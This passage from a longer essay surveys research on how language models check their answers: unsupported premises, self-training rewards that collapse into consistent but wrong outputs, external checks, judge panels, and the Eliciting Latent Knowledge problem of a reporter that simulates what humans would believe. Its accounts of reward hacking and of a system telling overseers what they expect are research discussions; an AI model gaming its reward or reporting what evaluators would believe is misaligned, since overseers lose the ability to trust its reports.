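A review can fail because the answer seems to have all the information it needs. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested this by adding an unsupported premise to arithmetic word problems. Some premises supplied a number the model could use, and others didn't help. In one problem that asked for a total in dollars, the usable premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, and the useless one was that Jones was born in Ohio. The original problem supported neither. Madiraju also varied whether the premise was about a person in the problem or someone not mentioned in it, and gave 150 problems of each type to four open models.

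A model given the premise about Ohio replied that the problem contained no financial information, so the total could not be determined. Given the invented price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered 42. Across the models, responses called a question unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise was usable. For the largest model, Gemma-4-26B, the share of responses that did so fell from 91% to 79% when the premise concerned someone in the problem, and the share that gave an answer anyway rose from 23% to 49%.

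Madiraju acknowledges that these premises were unsupported rather than known to be false, and that the models had no instruction to reject them. Working out a total from a price the questioner has supplied is normal cooperation. A test on a smaller model, Gemma-4-E2B, is better evidence of a failure to check. Madiraju took a worked solution and either deleted a number near the end or replaced it with a wrong one. The model reached the right answer 98% of the time after a deletion but only 35% of the time after a replacement. It could have checked the wrong number against the problem, but it pointed out the error in only 34% of all replacements, including those earlier in the solution.

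The pattern changed when the models judged someone else's solution. Gemma-4-26B rejected 29% of solutions containing an invented fact and only 5% of those with a missing step. So models don't always detect missing steps more easily than invented facts. But when a model has to produce an answer, a plausible invented fact can be harder to catch than missing information. The *Varghese* citation had a party, a court and a date, so a check for missing information would have found nothing wrong.

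### Rewards without an answer key

In ordinary reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model answers each problem several times, and a program checks the answers against an answer key or a proof checker tests the proofs. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. Self-training instead calculates the reward from the model's own outputs.

One such reward uses a majority vote. If 20 of a model's 32 answers to a problem are 12, those 20 each earn 1 and the others earn 0. TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, works this way. Another method, Intuitor, rewards *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the reward for an answer *y* as

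*r*(*y*) = average over the tokens in *y* of D(U ‖ π),

where π is the model's distribution over possible next tokens, U gives them all equal probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With only four possible tokens, probabilities of 25% each would score 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% would score 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would score 2.08. Neither reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

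Both can work surprisingly well at first. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result in which TTRL raised a model's majority-vote accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems, using its own majority votes as the answers, and tested it on separate competition problems. At its best, it was about twice as accurate as the original model. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers.

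### From improvement to collapse

The third set was larger and harder, with 17,398 problems. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly rose. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns a perfect reward because the answers always agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a less obvious version where the reasoning stays mostly orderly but the model puts a wrong, consistent answer in the final answer box.

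He et al. compared five self-generated rewards and found that all of them eventually failed. One led to very short answers and two others to repetition, while majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports failures under long training in every model tested except one specialised in mathematics, which remained stable only with majority voting. For programming, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports early benefits followed by a risk of reinforcing wrong solutions.

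The mathematics of a single problem explains much of this. He and colleagues show that if training fully optimised for the current majority answer, it would multiply that answer's odds by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is 2 and the majority answer starts with a probability of 40%. Its probability then rises to 57%, 73% and 84% over three rounds, whether it is right or wrong. In practice each training step achieves only part of this increase, but the answer's probability still approaches 100% if it remains the majority answer. He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related confidence reward. On only three problems did training change whether the model's leading answer was correct. On the other 22, it only made the model more confident.

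So the reward and accuracy rise together only while the favoured answers are mostly right. Later, the model can raise its reward by becoming more consistent without becoming more accurate, as the fuel gauge in Roxanne's record gets a perfect score by agreeing with itself. This may be why the model trained on its own majority answers about charts lost accuracy.

Training on a small set of problems can avoid collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but not with 512 or more. With few problems, the model soon settles on one answer to each problem, and its weights change less. Shafayat and colleagues delayed collapse by using only the easiest third of their large set. They could identify these problems without an answer key by choosing the ones where the model's answers agreed most.

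Another remedy is to stop training at the peak. Shafayat and colleagues found a good stopping point using true answers to just 1% of the problems, or about 174. A second team, He and colleagues, proposes counting the steps before collapse to predict, with little compute, which models will benefit from ordinary training. They say this needs no true answers, but they define collapse by how often the reward matches the true one, which they can't calculate without an answer key. A sudden jump in the reward could warn of collapse without a key, though it wouldn't show how accurate the model had been before.

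### Why training on wrong votes can help

The theorem about a single problem can't explain why self-training sometimes corrects answers to other problems. Wilson and colleagues trained a model on its own majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems outside the training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times the number expected to change from resampling alone.

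Their explanation is that each training step combines hundreds of problems into one change to the model's weights. Mistakes peculiar to individual problems push the weights in unrelated directions, so their effects largely cancel out. Habits that help with many problems, such as setting up an equation correctly, push the weights in a common direction, so their effects add up.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the change each reward would make with the change true answers would make. They scored the match on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and −1 means opposite directions. Sampling error can push the estimated scores slightly above 1.

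| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Match with training on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True rewards, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True rewards, some reversed according to the answer's length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True rewards, more reversed according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Random errors did little harm even when they affected a fifth of the rewards, but the same number of errors did great damage when they followed a rule, because they all pushed the model towards the same bad habit.

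The two kinds of training produced different results despite the close match at each step. On a set of 500 problems, 20 steps of majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers from 74.7% to 77.2%, whereas training on true answers raised it to 84.5%. Wilson and colleagues say their measurements of single steps don't explain this gap. The training runs were also short and used only one model. The researchers expect self-training to do worse where many errors have a common cause, as with popular misconceptions.

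These gains don't require new information about the world. A model may already know how to solve a type of problem but use the right method only some of the time. Self-training can make it use that method more often, including on problems it hasn't seen, but the gains are limited. When Song and colleagues had models repeatedly filter their own answers and train on the ones they kept, the generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied. A model became more likely to find the right answer in a few attempts but less likely to find it in many, probably because filtering had removed rare but correct answers.

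Self-training can go further when a problem contains everything needed to check the answer. He et al. trained models on puzzles in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and used each model's own check of the arithmetic as the reward. One model's score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%, without the collapse seen with the confidence rewards. A model can't check a stranger's birthday this way. If it has never read the date, it can't learn it by voting, and training on the vote would only make it more confident in its guess.

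## What checks from outside add

A model that has never read a person's birthday can still give the right date if a program looks it up in a register. But the date, like retrieved documents, test results and sensor readings, reaches the model as tokens, and the model's own guesses are tokens too. If everything a model uses must first become tokens, this raises the question of what makes any check external.

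### How the symbols got there

Whether a check gives a model information about the outside world depends on what caused the symbols it receives. If a court's database returns "no such case", the result would have been different had the court decided the case. If the model produces the symbols itself, as in ChatGPT's "double-checking", the court's decision would have made no difference. The same is true of people. Everything we see reaches the brain as nerve signals, but we can still find out whether it is raining by looking out of the window, because the rain affects those signals.

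By this standard, training text also carries evidence from outside, since people wrote much of it in response to the world. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes this inherited evidence from live evidence. An output is *answerable* to a fact if a mismatch between them can affect whether a system produces, accepts or withdraws the output. Answerability is *derivative* when a model learned from text in which people had corrected such mismatches, and *live* when a new mismatch can still change the output.

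A model inherits the standards people used to correct the text it was trained on. Propagandists revise their work to please an audience or a party, so training on propaganda does little to make a model's outputs answerable to the facts. Training against a proof checker or software tests is much better, because these test whether the answer is right. But the checking ends when training does, and a model that learned arithmetic this way still has no access to today's sales figures.

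Reynolds therefore assesses *arrangements*, meaning a model and the records, tools, sensors and people that can affect its output on a particular task. The court clerk was not part of the arrangement when Schwartz received ChatGPT's answer that *Varghese* was real, but she could have been if he had called her before filing.

### Two ways to report 3.2 milligrams of lead

One of Reynolds's examples is the claim that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. A model working from text alone might produce this sentence because laboratory reports often contain such numbers. A laboratory might produce it by measuring the lead with a calibrated assay (a chemical test) and recording the result. The sentence means the same thing in both cases. But if the sample had contained 6 mg, only the assay would have given a different number.

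Reynolds requires five features for an arrangement to have corrective control, and so be able to find and repair new errors. The table applies them to the two arrangements.

| Feature | Text alone | Calibrated assay with records |
|---|---|---|
| *Target access*: changes in the sample reach the arrangement | The number would be the same for any sample | The instrument's signal depends on the lead in the sample |
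| *Detectability*: the arrangement can register an error against some standard | Only an unusual number would stand out | A standard with a known lead content exposes a faulty reading |
| *Independence*: the check doesn't repeat the original error | A second answer comes from the same weights | Someone else prepared the standard without this instrument |
| *Attribution*: the error is specific enough to guide a response | Two different answers don't show which is wrong | The log shows when the readings began to drift |
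| *Effective uptake*: the arrangement can improve the output in time | The model can change its answer but has no measurement to correct it with | The laboratory can recalibrate and amend the report |

Suppose the laboratory tests a standard that contains 5.0 mg of lead and the instrument reads 5.5 mg. The instrument reads 10% too high, so the sample probably contains about 2.9 mg. The text-only model could answer again or add that it had checked, but neither would bring its answer closer to 2.9 mg.

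An arrangement needs every feature to at least some degree. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separately calibrated monitor that correctly signals when the readings drift. If the staff ignore every alert, the arrangement lacks only effective uptake, but the wrong temperatures still go uncorrected. Corrections can also be short-lived. A user who points out a chatbot's mistake may get a better answer in that conversation, but the model's weights don't change, and unless the system saves the correction, the next user may get the original mistake.

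### Which aid should help with which task

Reynolds uses this account to predict where different aids will help. These are predictions, and the paper does not test them on real systems.

- Retrieving documents should help most with recent or obscure facts that someone has recorded, and with exact quotations and citations. It should help much less when the answer requires a new observation or experiment.
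- Calculators and code should help when the model calls the right tool and interprets the result correctly, especially if it can revise its work after a failed test.
- Images should help a model recognise objects before they help it make calibrated measurements.
- Training on human ratings should improve conversation more than accuracy, unless the raters have evidence about the facts.
- Sampling several answers should help when a model's reasoning is inconsistent, but it adds no new evidence about the world.

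Reynolds proposes testing some of this with two sets of medical questions, one about recommendations in published guidelines and one whose answers depend on a patient's current measurements. Retrieval should mainly help with the first set, and a measuring tool with the second. If retrieval alone helped about equally with both, that would be evidence against the account.

Even the predicted result would not show that all five features are needed, because it would also follow from a simpler theory, that models do better when they have more of the relevant information. Reynolds accepts this and says the account must also predict results for new combinations of aids and tasks better than the simpler theory does. Until someone tests this, the five features are best treated as a checklist for finding what an arrangement lacks.

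The checklist is useful because an aid can be present without helping. A search tool may return last year's record, half of the right record, or a passage that only resembles the question. Reynolds calls such an aid "decorative". The output seems to be based on a source, but the facts did not influence it.

### One look at the source

In *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, Gupta (2026) studied what happens when models rely on one another's reports. The experiment used a register with 16 slots that should all record the same fact, such as whether a software feature is on. At the start, 14 were wrong. At each ordinary step, a model read three random slots, judged which value was most plausible, and wrote it into a random slot. The model was told that the reports might be wrong, but it could not consult the source.

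In preliminary tests, GPT-4.1 mini gave the wrong value in 95 of 96 cases when two of the three reports were wrong, and in 2 of 96 when only one was. Following the majority was reasonable, since the model had no other information. But when 14 of 16 slots are wrong, at least two of three random reports are wrong about 96% of the time, so these updates mostly preserve the error.

Gupta then considered checks that copy the true value from the source into one random slot. If the models always follow the majority, nine checks in a row bring the expected number of wrong slots just below half, but the register recovers only 52% of the time. A 95% chance of recovery takes 23 checks, more than the number of slots, because random checks often land on slots that are already right. In the live experiment, each run had 12 checks, which came early, late or at intervals. The differences between schedules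 were too uncertain to show that any one was better.

So many checks are needed only because each one corrects a single slot. As Gupta points out, a system that can read the source once and copy the value into all 16 slots removes the error completely. One live source helps more here than any number of reports that models have copied from each other. The experiment also shows that a correct value does little good if the next few updates overwrite it.

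### Checking what a panel accepts

When judges share errors, as the panels in earlier experiments did, checking only their disagreements misses the mistakes they all make. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) propose instead checking the cases where the judges agree. They gave three small open models true claims from a fact-checking dataset and false versions made by changing a number or a name. Of the false numbers that a stronger model could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9%, about three times as many as they would have if their errors were independent.

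JuryProbe first tests a panel of judges on claims labelled as false. If the judges miss the same ones too often, it sends every claim that a majority accepts back to the same judges, now with a trusted reference. On new claims, this reduced the share of false numbers the panel accepted from 42.7% to zero, and of false names from 11.9% to zero. Rechecking only the claims the judges disagreed on still let through 20.1% of the false numbers.

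The improvement came from the references. Whenever JuryProbe classes a panel as risky, it checks everything the panel accepts, just as a simpler rule would. JuryProbe's contribution is deciding when this is worthwhile. It doesn't correct wrongly rejected claims, so the panel still accepted only 58% of the true claims about numbers. Giving the judges a reference for every claim let them accept all the true claims and none of the false ones, but took about twice as many checks.

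These references were ideal, since each one directly contradicted the altered detail. Zhou and Lin also tried a weak search method on scientific claims, and the poor references it returned mostly made the panel too strict. The panel accepted about 2% of the false claims, down from 21%, but it also accepted only about 30% of the true claims, down from 60%.

References did not help in the same way on claims that contradicted themselves. The judges accepted 13.8% of the false claims when they had references and only 1.3% when they didn't, though without references they also rejected nearly half of the true ones. Judges with a reference had to decide whether the claim agreed with it, which may have drawn their attention away from the contradiction. An internal check is the natural way to find such contradictions.

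A panel's test results can also go out of date. When Zhou and Lin replaced an easy set of false claims with the altered numbers, a panel that had passed the original test accepted 42.9% of them. They needed new labelled examples to find out that the panel had become unreliable.

### A correct diagnosis and a failed repair

Good evidence doesn't guarantee a good decision. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 tune the settings of a small image-recognition network. After each change, the model could see the network's error and other measurements, and had to explain what was wrong and choose a new setting. Its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, but its changes improved the network only 60% of the time.

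In one case, the system correctly identified that a new training method had made the network unstable. It tried to fix this by limiting the size of each adjustment, but the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17. In Reynolds's terms, the system had access to the problem and could attribute it, but did not turn the diagnosis into an improvement. The measurements showed that the fix had failed, which an explanation alone could not have done.

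The pattern reversed when the model tuned a compiler, a program that translates code into computer instructions. There, 72% of its changes helped, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. In one test, it predicted that a change would speed up the program by reducing failed memory look-ups. The program became about 1% faster, but the rate of failed look-ups hardly changed.

Chacón Sartori attributes the reversal to how much of each system the model could observe. The two tasks also differed in the number of options and in how much established advice the model could have read, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. It does show that a successful action is weak evidence for the explanation that comes with it.

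### Who checks the instrument?

Every outside check can be wrong. An instrument can drift, an answer key can contain a mistake, and a human judge can get tired or share a popular misconception. The laboratory tests its assay with a standard, but someone had to measure the lead in that standard with another instrument that also needed calibration. If every check needed a further check before we could trust it, the problem of the criterion would return.

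The best reply is that no check has to be final, because independent sources can correct one another. Reynolds gives the history of *fever* as an example. People first recognised fever by how hot someone felt. Thermometers then showed that this could mislead, calibration standards exposed faulty thermometers, and doctors used records to revise their estimates of normal body temperature. They could make these corrections without starting from a perfect thermometer.

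The same approach works when sources conflict. In another of Reynolds's examples, an inspector thinks a platform looks level, but a calibrated instrument shows too steep a slope, and technicians report that the instrument is working normally. To decide which to trust, people have to consider how reliable the inspector's eye and the instrument have each been, and how often each has been used to catch the other's mistakes. The radar at Thule was an outside source, but the people assessing its alarm doubted it partly because they knew from another source where Khrushchev was.

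Agreement between separate instruments differs from coherence between statements because each instrument has its own connection to the sample. Chacón Sartori discusses a comparison by the philosopher Susan Haack that helps to show the difference. In a crossword, each answer has to fit both its clue and the answers that cross it. Solvers can revise any answer, but they can't make up the clues. Each instrument's connection to the sample works like a clue, so separate readings can support each other. But two laboratories that use the same contaminated standard could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

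The reply won't satisfy a sceptic who doubts all our sources at once, but a laboratory only needs to know whether this instrument is reading too high today.

### What is true and what a person would believe

Human judgement is harder to correct in this way when people can't tell that they have made a mistake. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imaginary vault. An AI system protects a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. It uses a network to predict what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. Some actions keep the diamond safe and others let a thief replace it with a perfect fake, but the camera shows the same picture in both cases.

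To predict the picture correctly, the network has probably represented the theft in some form. To find out whether the diamond is still there, its developers train a *reporter*, an added part of the network that answers questions. They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would fit this training data, a *direct translator* that puts the network's own information about the vault into words and a *human simulator* that works out what a person watching the video would believe.

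| What happens | People's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last case, which the developers have to leave out of training because they can't label it correctly. Both reporters get the same score even if every training label is right, and the human simulator scores higher if people make some mistakes, because it reproduces those mistakes. This resembles the case of the pupil whose answers fit "+2" up to 1000, except that no teacher can see when the answers go wrong.

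Christiano and colleagues think installing more sensors is sensible, but worry that a sufficiently capable system could find plans that fool all the sensors. They also consider having a person secretly tamper with the camera and then label what really happened. This would penalise a reporter that only simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a very careful viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics no person understands. Expert-labelled falsehoods have the same limit, since experts can label only what they can find out.

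*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a theorem. It proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that predicts the evaluators' verdicts can behave exactly like an honest one throughout training, so the feedback can't distinguish them. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce a dishonest system, or how likely that is.

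In one of their examples, a model answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, but the station's wind gauge is stuck at "no wind". If developers mark the answers against the same gauge, a model does best by repeating the faulty reading. If they use observations from another station, a model that knows about the fault does better by estimating the wind from other evidence. This works only for things that someone can observe. If nobody recorded whether the sun was shining, the developers can't mark answers about sunshine.

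The theorem does not rule out methods that examine how a system reaches its answers, though these have difficulties too. One idea is to reward reporters whose answers depend closely on the network's internal state, which a human simulator largely ignores. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a reporter could still earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. The Center now aims to find detailed explanations of how networks produce their behaviour and use them to detect misalignment, according to the post *returning to arc*.

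In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a small model during training how reliable its feedback was. The model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. Training often rewarded it for accepting wrong answers, but each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers then tested it with a prompt describing an evaluator who could not be swayed, which it had not seen in training. It accepted an average of 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions, but the method failed in three of nine runs. It also requires developers to know how unreliable their feedback is. They could easily check the sums in this test, but on tasks where they can't check the answers, they would not know which of their labels were wrong.

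### Questions with no check at hand

For some questions, no outside check is available when someone needs the answer. Next month's events will show whether a forecast was right, but a person who has to act today can consult only the forecaster's past record. Questions about what would have happened are even harder to check, because a doctor who gives a patient one drug can't observe how the same patient would have done on another.

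Historical questions can become hard to check when records burn or witnesses die. In frontier science, the instruments needed to check a claim may not exist yet. Reynolds expects corrections to be sparse in both fields, so models have less corrected text to learn from, as well as less available evidence to consult.

People can't judge some work well even with all the evidence in front of them. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic contrasts failures such as deception, for which researchers have public tests, with tasks such as eliciting latent knowledge, where a human judge may miss errors. An AI system could produce a plausible solution to such a problem long before anyone could tell whether it worked.

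Some of these questions become checkable later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Nobody could confirm the inference with the naked eye, but in September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope near the predicted place, found the planet, and corrected its calculated position by about one degree.
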